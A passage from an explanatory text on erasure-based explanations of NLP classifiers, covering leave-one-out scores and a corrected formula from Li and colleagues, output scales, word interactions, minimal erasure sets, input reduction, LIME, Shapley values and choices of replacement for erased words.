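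They measured the effect on the negative log-likelihood of the correct label, the same quantity that training usually minimises. Let $\ell_e$ be this quantity for an example $e$, let $\ell_e^{-d}$ be its value after erasing $d$, and let $N$ be the number of examples. In this notation, the paper prints the importance of $d$ as

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{e} \frac{\ell_e - \ell_e^{-d}}{\ell_e}$$

When $d$ is a word, the average covers the test examples that contain it. The score uses the correct label instead of the predicted one, so if the network misclassifies a sentence, the score shows which words helped or hindered the correct answer, not which words supported the network's answer.

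The printed formula has the wrong sign. A probability below 1 has a positive negative log-likelihood, so $\ell_e$ and $\ell_e^{-d}$ are both positive and the fraction can never exceed 1, although it can be any negative number. The paper's tables have the opposite limits. The highest score is 104, for "masterpiece", and the lowest in the main table of negative scores is −0.90 (an appendix goes down to −0.93). These numbers fit the formula with its numerator reversed:

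$$I(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{e} \left( \frac{\ell_e^{-d}}{\ell_e} - 1 \right)$$

This version cannot go below −1 and has no upper limit. It also agrees with the text of the paper, where a negative score means that the network does better without the word. The paper calls the quantity in the fraction the log-likelihood but defines it with a minus sign. Removing that sign would not correct the formula, because it cancels in the fraction. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of explanation methods for sequences, reprinted the formula with the same error. Code that followed either paper's formula would rank the most important words last.

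### Why the output scale matters

Under the corrected formula, a score of 104 means that the negative log-likelihood was on average 105 times as large without the word. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.90 is enough to produce this score, and it would not change the classifier's label. The table compares four ways to measure the effect of an erasure. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two classes is the difference between their logits.

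| Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds | Corrected ratio of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.7 | 104 |
| 0.99 to 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 50 |
| 0.60 to 0.21 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The two falls of 0.39 are equal in probability, but the ratio is 50 for one and about 2 for the other. Log-probability ranks them in the opposite order because it depends on the factor by which the probability shrinks. Log-odds treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Erasing a word lowers the log-odds by the same amount in every text if the classifier simply adds up evidence from words and converts the total into a probability, as in the earlier example with "dreadful" and "dull".

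The ratio is so large because its denominator is close to zero. When $p$ is near 1, $-\log p$ is approximately $1 - p$, so the ratio is roughly the factor by which the odds fall. In the first row the odds drop from 999 to 9, a factor of 111, and the ratio is 104. The ratio therefore exaggerates effects on predictions that were already nearly certain.

The choice among the four scales doesn't change how leave-one-out ranks the words within a single text. Every reduced text is compared with the same full text, and on each scale the score rises as the class's probability after erasure falls. The ranking can change if the score uses a single class's logit instead, because erasing a word can lower the logit of "positive" and still raise its probability if the logit of "negative" falls further.

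Integrated gradients are more sensitive to the choice of scale, because they combine gradients from many points at which the probability differs. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used them to explain the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens. The rank correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

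Leave-one-out scores cause problems when averaged over texts. One sentence with a score of 104 outweighs a hundred sentences with scores of −0.90, since no score can go below −1. Shapley values have a similar problem. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) presents summaries over many examples that rank the most important features differently for probabilities than for log-odds.

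Log-probability also has a weakness near certainty, where it is almost flat. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that this flatness suppresses the gradients of confidently predicted tokens when researchers trace an output back to training text, and that log-odds gave considerably better results. For leave-one-out, a difference in probability seems the natural measure of how much the classifier's answer changed, and a difference in log-odds seems the natural measure of how much evidence the word supplied, while it is harder to find a use for which the ratio is the right measure.

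### Sentiment words in three networks

Li and colleagues computed their ratio for a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, the same three types as in the 2015 paper. The networks sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and were right on 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of them respectively. These are a few of the average scores:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Simple network |
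|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| pathetic | 17 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the words at the top of the three lists express strong opinions, which is reassuring because the method was given no list of sentiment words. The scores are generally highest for the bidirectional LSTM and lowest for the simple network. This order holds for eight of the ten sentiment words that Li and colleagues selected for comparison, all except "hated" and "love". In one of their example sentences, the LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark that had little effect on the simple network. Li and colleagues concluded that the gates in an LSTM probably help it focus on words that indicate sentiment.

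The 2015 paper had reached much the same conclusion from gradients. The agreement gives the conclusion some support, because erasure requires no back-propagation and so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. But the ratio also depends on how confident each network is. Suppose erasing a word lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 2 in two networks. The ratio is 6.2 for a network that started at a probability of 0.99 and 2.1 for one that started at 0.50. The more accurate networks in the experiment may well have been more confident in the correct labels, in which case some of the difference in the table would appear even if the words had equal effects on the log-odds. Comparing changes in log-odds would have avoided this problem.

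Another reason for caution about the very high scores is that "masterpiece" and "stillborn" are uncommon words, and the tables do not give the number of sentences behind each average. A few nearly certain predictions could account for a score of 104.

### Embedding dimensions and hidden units

The same formula can show which parts of a word embedding a network uses. Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight word-level tasks, including naming parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how frequent a word is. The inputs were pretrained 50-dimensional embeddings from word2vec and GloVe. After training, they set one dimension to zero at a time and measured the change.

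With GloVe embeddings, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and trained the networks again, dimension 26 became dominant. The importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both. Both dimensions are related to word frequency. The size of a word's value in dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variation in frequency between words ($R^2 = 0.55$), and the size of its value in dimension 26 accounts for 27%. Word2vec has no such dimension, presumably because its training procedure skips many occurrences of common words.

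Yet the networks did not need either dimension. After retraining with both removed, accuracy was 91.4% on parts of speech, up from 91.2%, and 95.9% on names, up from 95.4%. The paper reports that performance did not drop, which is true of nearly all the tasks, but the error in predicting frequency itself rose from 0.349 to 0.413. A high erasure score therefore shows that one trained network depends on a feature, but not that the task requires it, since another network may get the same information from other features.

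Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, also spread the importance more evenly across dimensions, because a network cannot rely on one dimension that is often missing.

Li and colleagues also erased hidden units. In the part-of-speech tagger, importance was more concentrated among the input dimensions and spread more evenly across the higher layers. They inferred that the network draws information from a few inputs and then distributes it, so losing any one higher unit does little harm. A low score for a hidden unit may therefore mean only that other units carry the same information.

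### What negative scores reveal about errors

A negative score means that the word made the correct label less likely. Li and colleagues listed the most negative cases and read the sentences. The lowest score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". By the corrected formula, erasing the word cut the negative log-likelihood to a tenth of its original value. For example, if the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.10, erasing "revelatory" would have raised it to 0.79.

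They found four kinds of error:

- **Description.** The word describes something in the film and expresses no opinion of it, like "shame" in a sentence about a film that "evokes shame" in its audience, or "happy" in "happy ending".
- **Reversal.** The context turns the word's usual sentiment around, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- **Unreality or irony.** In "i should be enjoying this", the reviewer is not enjoying it. Another reviewer wrote that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" was to lower one's expectations, and here "best" scored −0.80.
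- **Concession.** The sentence grants a point that it then outweighs, as in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

Four years later, in *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) used gradients to explain why a classifier mislabeled the sentence about lowering expectations. "Best" again stood out as the word behind the wrong label. They then searched for the training examples responsible and found phrases such as "another best of the year selection". This suggests that the classifier failed because it had not learned to distinguish "best" used as praise from "best" in "the best way to".

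The appendix contains many cases that fit none of the four patterns. "Captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", although the review is positive and the word is sincere praise. This is probably because the correct label is "positive", not "very positive", and the word may have pushed the network one class too far. "Enjoyable" and "entertaining" appear in the lists with the same label. A negative score can therefore indicate a mistake about an opinion's strength as well as its direction.

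In a few cases the score depends more on the remaining text than on the erased word. One complete test example is "brimful.", labelled neutral, and the word scores −0.86 in the simple network. Erasing it leaves only a full stop, and the network evidently gave the neutral label a higher probability for the full stop alone.

Li and colleagues found their patterns by reading the extreme cases and did not count how often each occurs, so the patterns are best treated as hypotheses. Anyone can test them by writing new sentences with, say, concessive clauses and checking whether the network fails on them more often than on other sentences.

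### What one score establishes

Erasing a word is an intervention on the classifier's input, so the score measures the exact causal effect of the erasure on the output, for this classifier, this text and whatever replaces the word. That effect includes any side effects of the erasure, such as broken grammar, and the score alone cannot separate these from the effect of the word's meaning.

A word can score near zero and still be relevant, because another word, like "appalling" beside "dreadful", may be enough for the same label. For the same reason, the scores need not add up to the effect of erasing all the words together. In the earlier model with "dreadful" and "dull", erasing each word separately lowers the probability by amounts that add up to 0.765, but erasing both lowers it by 0.946. As Liaw and colleagues note, leave-one-out, unlike Shapley values, measures only the effect of deleting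 one word from the full text.

A word's score is also specific to one sentence. "Best" averages 4.9 in the bidirectional LSTM but scores −0.80 in the remark about lowering one's expectations. It would be misleading to use the sentence score to describe "best" in general, or the average to explain that sentence.

Small edits to a text can change which word leave-one-out ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to six classifiers before and after edits such as swapping letters, deleting words and replacing words with synonyms. In the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the top word changed in 47% of cases, and just as often when they counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The figure was about 3% for synonyms alone and 83% for deleted words. Their printed formula compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word would count as a change even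 if the top word stayed the same. If their code does the same, the figure for deletions is too high.

In four classifiers built from generative models, the top word changed in only 12.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have more stable explanations. But they measured differences in probability and resolved ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that its probability stays at 1.00 whichever word is missing, every word scores zero, the leftmost word ranks first both before and after the edit, and the explanation looks perfectly stable. Repeating the comparison in log-odds, with enough decimal places to break the ties, would show how much of the difference is real.

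## Erasing several words together

Leave-one-out erasure misses important words when other words in the text provide the same evidence, and it gives confusing scores to words that change each other's meaning. Erasing several words at once can reveal both kinds of interaction, but a text has far too many combinations of words to try them all.

### Redundancy and negation

Suppose a classifier judges a review negative if it contains "awful" or "terrible", and a review contains both. Erasing either word alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, but erasing both reverses the label. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) produced this effect in recent models, which made confident decisions that erasing any one word did not change.

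Negation is the opposite case. In "the film is not bad", "not" means little alone and "bad" alone would count against the film, but together they are mild praise. The table gives invented probabilities for both cases.

| Words present | "awful", "terrible": probability of "negative" | "not", "bad": probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Only the first | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Only the second | 0.97 | 0.05 |
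| Neither | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.75 and "bad" a score of 0.30. These scores add up to 1.05, but erasing both words lowers the probability by only 0.30. The positive score also makes "bad" look like praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the classifier's score from positive to negative, while methods that give one score per word treat both "never" and "fails" as positive.

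The interaction between two words $a$ and $b$ measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. If $v$ is the class score when only the listed words of the pair are present, it is

$$I = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset)$$

*ProxySPEX* (2025) calls an interaction synergistic if the words contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and redundant if they contribute less. Here $I$ is 0.75 for "not" and "bad" and −0.92 for "awful" and "terrible". The effect of erasing both words equals the sum of their leave-one-out scores minus $I$, so if both scores are zero and $I$ is −0.92, the effect is 0.92.

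Switching to log-odds removed the redundancy between "dreadful" and "dull" in the earlier model. No change of scale helps with "awful" and "terrible", because erasing either word alone leaves the output unchanged.

### The smallest set that changes the label

Instead of dividing the credit among words, an explanation can name a set of words that change the label when they all go. If $D$ is a set of words from the text $x$, the problem is

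$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x - D) \neq \text{label}(x)$$

In the negative review, the smallest set of words whose erasure changes the classifier's decision is "awful" and "terrible". In "the film is not bad", it is "not" alone. That result is correct, but it leaves out "bad", even though "not" would have had no effect without it.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, about a billion for 30 words and about $10^{36}$ for 120. Starting with the smallest sets helps if the answer is a small set. For a 120-word text, testing every set of up to three words takes about 288,000 runs of the classifier, but the sets of five words alone would take another 191 million. There is no general shortcut, because in a nonlinear classifier the effect of erasing several words together does not follow from the effects of erasing each one.

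Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed a search that tries only promising sets. Their data came from a firm that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable web pages, and their classifiers sorted pages into "adult" and "non-adult". They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, with the condition that removing only some of them does not. Such a set is minimal, but another explanation may still have fewer words. The search works as follows:

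1. Erase each word alone, and record it as an explanation if the class changes.
2. From the sets that have not changed the class, take the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards a change. Form new sets by adding each remaining word to it.
3. Skip any new set that contains an explanation already found. Test the others, and record those that change the class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 30 times.

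Each round takes at most one run of the classifier per word, so a 120-word text needs fewer than 4,000 runs. Martens and Provost prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, the first explanation found has the fewest possible words. The score of such a classifier is a sum of one contribution per word, so removing the words with the largest contributions first brings it below the threshold in the fewest removals.

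They have no such guarantee for nonlinear classifiers. They tried to replace groups of words in each explanation with smaller groups, which shortened the explanation in fewer than 1% of cases, but they tested only a limited number of combinations. Redundant words are a particular problem for this search. In a long review that contains "awful" and "terrible", erasing any single word leaves the score unchanged, so the scores don't guide the search to either word, and it may use up its 30 rounds on other words.

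The firm's 25,706 pages had a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Martens and Provost trained a linear classifier and a nonlinear one, which classified 96.2% and 93.3% of test pages correctly. Both ignored word order, so a page with some words removed was still an ordinary input. With a limit of 30 words, the search found explanations for 84% of the linear classifier's "adult" decisions and 82% of the nonlinear one's. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words for the linear classifier and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about 3 seconds for the linear classifier and 169 seconds for the nonlinear one, mainly because the nonlinear classifier was slow to run.

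The explanations varied a lot from page to page. Those for 100 pages used 810 different words, and a list of the linear classifier's highest-weighted words would have needed more than 2,000 entries to explain half of the pages. Some words looked odd at first, such as "welcome", which appeared beside "enter" and "adult" because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Other explanations showed that the classifier was right and the human label was wrong.

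Wrong "adult" decisions were easier to explain than correct ones. The search found explanations for 90.3% of the wrong decisions, averaging 9.2 words, and for 76.0% of the correct ones, averaging 15.3 words. A page full of adult vocabulary may have no short explanation, since dozens of words would have to be erased before the class changed.

The search found an average of 25 explanations per page for the linear classifier, which Martens and Provost took as a sign of redundant evidence. The count probably exaggerates the redundancy. The three explanations they print for one page share six words and differ only in the seventh, because the search added different last words to the same partial set.

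Garreau (2023) later proposed FRED, which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal affects the prediction most.

### Learning which words to erase

Li and colleagues' 2016 paper, which introduced their erasure formula, also trained a second network to find the smallest set of words whose erasure changes the classifier's label. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The second network, called the policy, receives the vector that the classifier computes at each word and outputs a probability of erasing that word. After the policy has processed the text, the classifier labels the remaining words. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

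Let $z_t$ be 1 if the policy erases word $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{label changes}]}{|D|} - \gamma \sum_{t} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is zero if the label stays the same and $1/|D|$ if it changes, so it is 0.5 when the change takes two erasures and 0.1 when it takes ten. The second term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for every switch between keeping and erasing within a sentence, which favours erasing whole phrases over scattered words.

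Because of the penalty, erasing the fewest words does not always get the highest reward. Erasing a four-word phrase in the middle of a sentence gets a reward of $1/4 - 2\gamma$, while erasing three separate words gets $1/3 - 6\gamma$. The phrase therefore gets the higher reward if $\gamma$ is larger than about 0.02. Erasing an entire sentence incurs no penalty. The policy is also trained to maximize the average reward over many texts, so it may miss a smaller set in any particular one.

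Li and colleagues tested the method on hotel reviews. They collected about 870,000 from TripAdvisor, averaging 120 words, with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for aspects of the hotel. They used the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. A guest who likes the rooms usually likes the service too, which makes it hard to tell which aspect a classifier is using. For each aspect, they therefore selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

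Li and colleagues explained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. According to the paper, the policy picked out phrases that expressed an opinion about the right aspect. It had to erase more words for the LSTM than for the memory network, and it sometimes erased passages about other aspects or the hotel as a whole. They took this as evidence that the memory network was the better classifier.

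The paper supports these findings with four sample reviews, marked up once for each classifier. It does not report the average number of erased words, the share of reviews whose label changed, or a comparison with a simpler search. The samples show that the method can produce sensible phrases, but not how often it does. The policy works from each classifier's internal vectors, so it may have erased more words for the LSTM because the LSTM's vectors were harder to learn from. This possibility also weakens the comparison between classifiers.

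The LSTM was also a weak classifier, predicting the rating for value correctly in 30.5% of reviews, compared with 46.1% for a linear classifier that used pairs of neighbouring words. Any change of label earns the reward, so erasing a set of words that moves a prediction from 4 to 3 counts as much as erasing one that moves it from 5 to 1.

### Input reduction

Removing the least important words shows which words are enough to keep the prediction. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", either word is enough to keep the prediction, so changing it requires removing both.

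Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called this procedure input reduction. They scored every word with gradient times input, removed the word with the lowest score, and repeated this on the shortened text as long as the prediction stayed the same. To find shorter texts, they followed up to five alternatives at each step. If the scores reflected the words' importance well, the remaining words should have been the ones that justified the prediction.

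The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. One model answered questions about a paragraph, and words were removed only from the question. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction of a sentence about a man and a woman dancing in the street, and kept that label when only "dancing" was left. The reduced text averaged 2.3 words for the questions about paragraphs, 1.5 for the sentence pairs and 2.3 for questions about photographs. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis.

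Unlike the models, people did much worse with the reduced questions. Their score on questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When they chose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words removed at random, they preferred the reduced one only about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete inputs, but never for being unsure about a fragment. A high probability therefore does not show that the input contains enough evidence for the answer. Erasure can also give an essential word a low score, because the model stays confident without it. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was the first word removed. A reader could no longer tell which team the question was about,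 but the model's confidence hardly changed.

The scores also changed as the text got shorter. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third, after a single unimportant word was removed. A word's score thus depends heavily on which other words are present, as one would expect if the words interact.

This does not show that the model based its original answer on "did". The procedure looks for fragments that keep the prediction, and at each step it removes the word whose loss should lower confidence least, so it partly selects for high confidence. But when Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the fragments were not just quirks of one network. Both models may have learned the same accidental associations from their training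 data.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the models by training them further to spread their probabilities across the possible answers on reduced inputs, while still rewarding correct answers on complete ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". The same training on randomly shortened inputs did not help. People did better on the repaired models' reduced inputs for all three tasks, though not for every kind of sentence pair.

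More recent models also depend on unexpected tokens. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed single tokens from questions given to GPT-5.2. For some questions, removing one token made accuracy collapse completely, and the tokens that caused large changes were often ones a human solver would not need. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) replaced a code model's highest-ranked input tokens one after another until its prediction flipped. In 83% of cases, the token whose replacement flipped the prediction was structural, such as a newline or a tab. However, that token was often the last of several replaced, so the earlier replacements may have contributed as much to the flip.

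### LIME and Shapley values

Two widely used methods test many combinations of erased words but still report one score per word. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* used to explain the newsgroup classifier, makes many copies of a text and deletes a random selection of words from each. It runs the classifier on all the copies and fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i$$

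Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is not, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the word's score. Copies that are closer to the original text count for more in the fit. (*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses fluent rewrites instead of deletions.)

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in random order and noting how much the class score changes when word $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

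$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the class score when only the words in $S$ are present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the most consequential choice in the method is often how to define $v$, which includes deciding what the classifier receives in place of the missing words. An exact calculation requires scoring all $2^n$ subsets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, fits a weighted sum to the scores of a sample of subsets, as LIME does, but gives the most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty.

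For the two invented examples, the exact values are easy to work out:

| | awful | terrible | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.375 | −0.075 |

Shapley values solve the redundancy problem here. "Awful" adds 0.92 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each word scores the average, 0.46. LIME also gives each word 0.46 if it weights all the copies equally. If it gives most of the weight to copies with only one word missing, its scores fall towards zero, like leave-one-out scores.

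Negation remains a problem because no single number can express both effects of a word like "bad". Adding "bad" lowers the probability by 0.45 if "not" is still absent and raises it by 0.30 if "not" is already present. The average is close to zero, which makes the word look almost irrelevant.

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, also reports interactions between words. Earlier methods that did this could handle only about 20 words or other inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few interactions matter. It describes the classifier's output as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether the number of words erased from a particular group is odd or even. It chooses which combinations of words to erase according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, and then uses the code to identify the large terms.

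With the paper's settings, SPEX needs about 38,000 model runs for a text of 1,000 words. It predicted the effects of new random erasures up to 20% better than methods that give each word one score. In the tests in *ProxySPEX*, however, SPEX identified influential inputs better than a simple weighted sum only for sentiment analysis. It did not do so in the other tasks because it had too few erasures to learn from.

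### Masks from a trained network

All these methods except the policy of Li and colleagues start from scratch with every text. Like that policy, the method in the DNA study by Berman and colleagues (2026) does most of its computation in advance. It adapts a method for images in which a second network, the Explainer, learns to cover the irrelevant parts of a picture. For a sequence of tokens, the Explainer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every token and class, and the method multiplies the token's embedding by that number.

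Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- **Classification.** The classifier should still give the correct label when it receives the masked sequence.
- **Uncertainty.** With the mask inverted, so that only the supposedly irrelevant tokens are visible, the probabilities should be nearly equal.
- **Area.** The mask should keep neither too much nor too little of the sequence.
- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring tokens should have similar values. This is the same sum of differences that Li and colleagues used against scattered erasures.

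The uncertainty term resembles the repair by Feng and colleagues, but it changes the mask and leaves the classifier as it is.

Berman and colleagues measured accuracy at three levels of biological classification, from four broad groups down to 1,878 genera, giving every class equal weight.

| Input to the classifier | Four broad groups | Genus |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
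| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Only the important stretches, cut out and classified separately | 70.0% | 36.3% |

The masks clearly separate more useful tokens from less useful ones. The last row also helps explain why rounding the masks lowered accuracy so much. Cutting out the zeroed embeddings did not restore any of the lost accuracy, as it should have if they had been disrupting the classification. This suggests that the tokens with low mask values were still supplying information, although short stretches may be harder to classify for other reasons. The pattern of mask values may also carry information about the class, since the Explainer takes the whole sequence as input.

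The explanations are long. About two thirds of the tokens have a mask value above 0.5, typically in three or four long stretches. Berman and colleagues find these stretches easier to read than LIME's scattered scores, but their comparison shows only one sequence, and the smoothness term is designed to produce long stretches. Readability also concerns an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the classifier.

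The Explainer is much faster than LIME on a large set. Training it took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and it then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification, or about a month per level for the same set. The Explainer needs access to the classifier's embeddings, and a new classifier would need a new Explainer. Berman and colleagues tested the method only on DNA and left text for future work.

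## What to put in place of an erased word

Leave-one-out erasure compares a classifier's class score for a text with its score when one word is missing. A classifier cannot process a gap, so the method must either replace the word or delete it and join the remaining text. Harbecke and Alt point out that the prediction for the incomplete text is not properly defined, so every method has to approximate it. The approximations differ enough to change which words look important.

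### Several ways to lose one word

Suppose a sentiment classifier built on BERT labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, and someone wants a score for "masterpiece".

Deleting the last word leaves the classifier with "It's a." and moves the full stop up one place. Few complete texts end this way. But the film-review dataset SST-2, which many explanation studies use, consists largely of phrases cut from longer sentences, so classifiers trained on it have processed many fragments.

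Using a zero vector keeps the erased word's position but replaces its embedding with zeros. No word has that embedding, so the classifier never received it in training. In some papers, "zero" instead means token 0 in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token. Padding normally fills the end of short texts, where the model ignores it, so the classifier was not trained on padding in the middle of a sentence.

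The unknown-word token stands for anything outside the vocabulary. Older classifiers with whole-word vocabularies received it in place of rare words. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the token rarely appears in its input.

BERT's pretraining used the mask token heavily, because the task was to predict the words behind it, but fine-tuning BERT as a classifier normally uses none. A related option is to leave the word in the text but block attention to it, so that no other position can use it.

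Replacing the erased word with another, such as "classic" or "failure", produces ordinary English. However, the new word has its own sentiment, so the score measures the difference between two words instead of the difference between a word and its absence.

| Replacement for "masterpiece" | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | What if the writer had left the word out? |
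| Zero vector | What if this position held an embedding that no word has? |
| Unknown-word token | What if the word were one that the vocabulary lacks? |
| Mask token | What if there were a word here, but a hidden one? |
| Blocked attention | What if the other positions could not use this word? |
| One substitute | What if the writer had chosen that word instead? |
| Average over likely substitutes | What does the word add to what its context already suggests? |

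### Why unfamiliar inputs mislead

The usual objection to masked inputs is that the class score may fall because the input is strange, rather than because the word is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this objection is too weak because, for one trained classifier, the replacement was the only change and so must have caused the fall.

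Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers take a score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on an input unlike any training text, the output depends more on accidents such as the random initial weights. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output for "masterpiece", the method replaces the word with a mask token and subtracts the output for the mask token alone, which the classifier never saw in training. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier outputs 0.98 for "masterpiece" and 0.90 for the mask token, the word scores 0.08. Retraining from different random weights might leave the word's output at 0.98 but change the mask token's to 0.20, which would raise the score to 0.78, even though the classifier may have learned exactly the same thing about "masterpiece" both times.

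The distortion can also favour one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and intact inputs. The imagined classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative would be an extreme case.

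Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its logits $z$ on masked inputs to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted output matches the classifier's prediction for the intact input, which takes only six numbers for two classes. The correction lowered the bias for images, text and tables, and it improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans. But if a two-class classifier has a single logit, the correction can only shift and stretch it, so leave-one-out would normally rank the words of a text exactly as before.

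Hase and colleagues also tested which replacements keep inputs most like a classifier's training data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews and on sentence pairs, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and took higher remaining accuracy as a sign of greater similarity. Mask tokens and blocked attention preserved the most accuracy. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. The mask token works fairly well even though it is absent from classifier training, perhaps because BERT's original training, which used it, carries over.

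Averaging over substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement, but two problems with the test make this result less telling. If the substitute is "failure", a classifier that answers "negative" has read a normal sentence correctly, yet the test counts the answer as an error. The comparison was also uneven, because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random maskings of each text for the other replacements but used only one masking for substitutes, since that method is so slow.

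### Averaging over likely words

The averaging method, called marginalisation, came to text from images. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) built on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which drew values for the missing feature without using the other features. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew each missing patch of 10 × 10 pixels from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels, ran the classifier on ten such samples per patch, and averaged the class probabilities. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object, but one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

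Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, did the same for text, with BERT as the source of likely words. Let $x_{i \to w}$ be the text with word $w$ in position $i$, and let $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ be the probability that BERT gives to $w$ when it sees only the other words. The prediction "without" word $i$ is then

$$P(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, P(c \mid x_{i \to w})$$

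With invented numbers, the calculation for "It's a masterpiece." could look like this:

| Word in the gap | Likelihood from the language model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| classic | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| comedy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| failure | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The weighted average is 0.63, so "masterpiece" scores 0.98 − 0.63 = 0.35. Kim and colleagues do the same subtraction with log-odds instead of probabilities.

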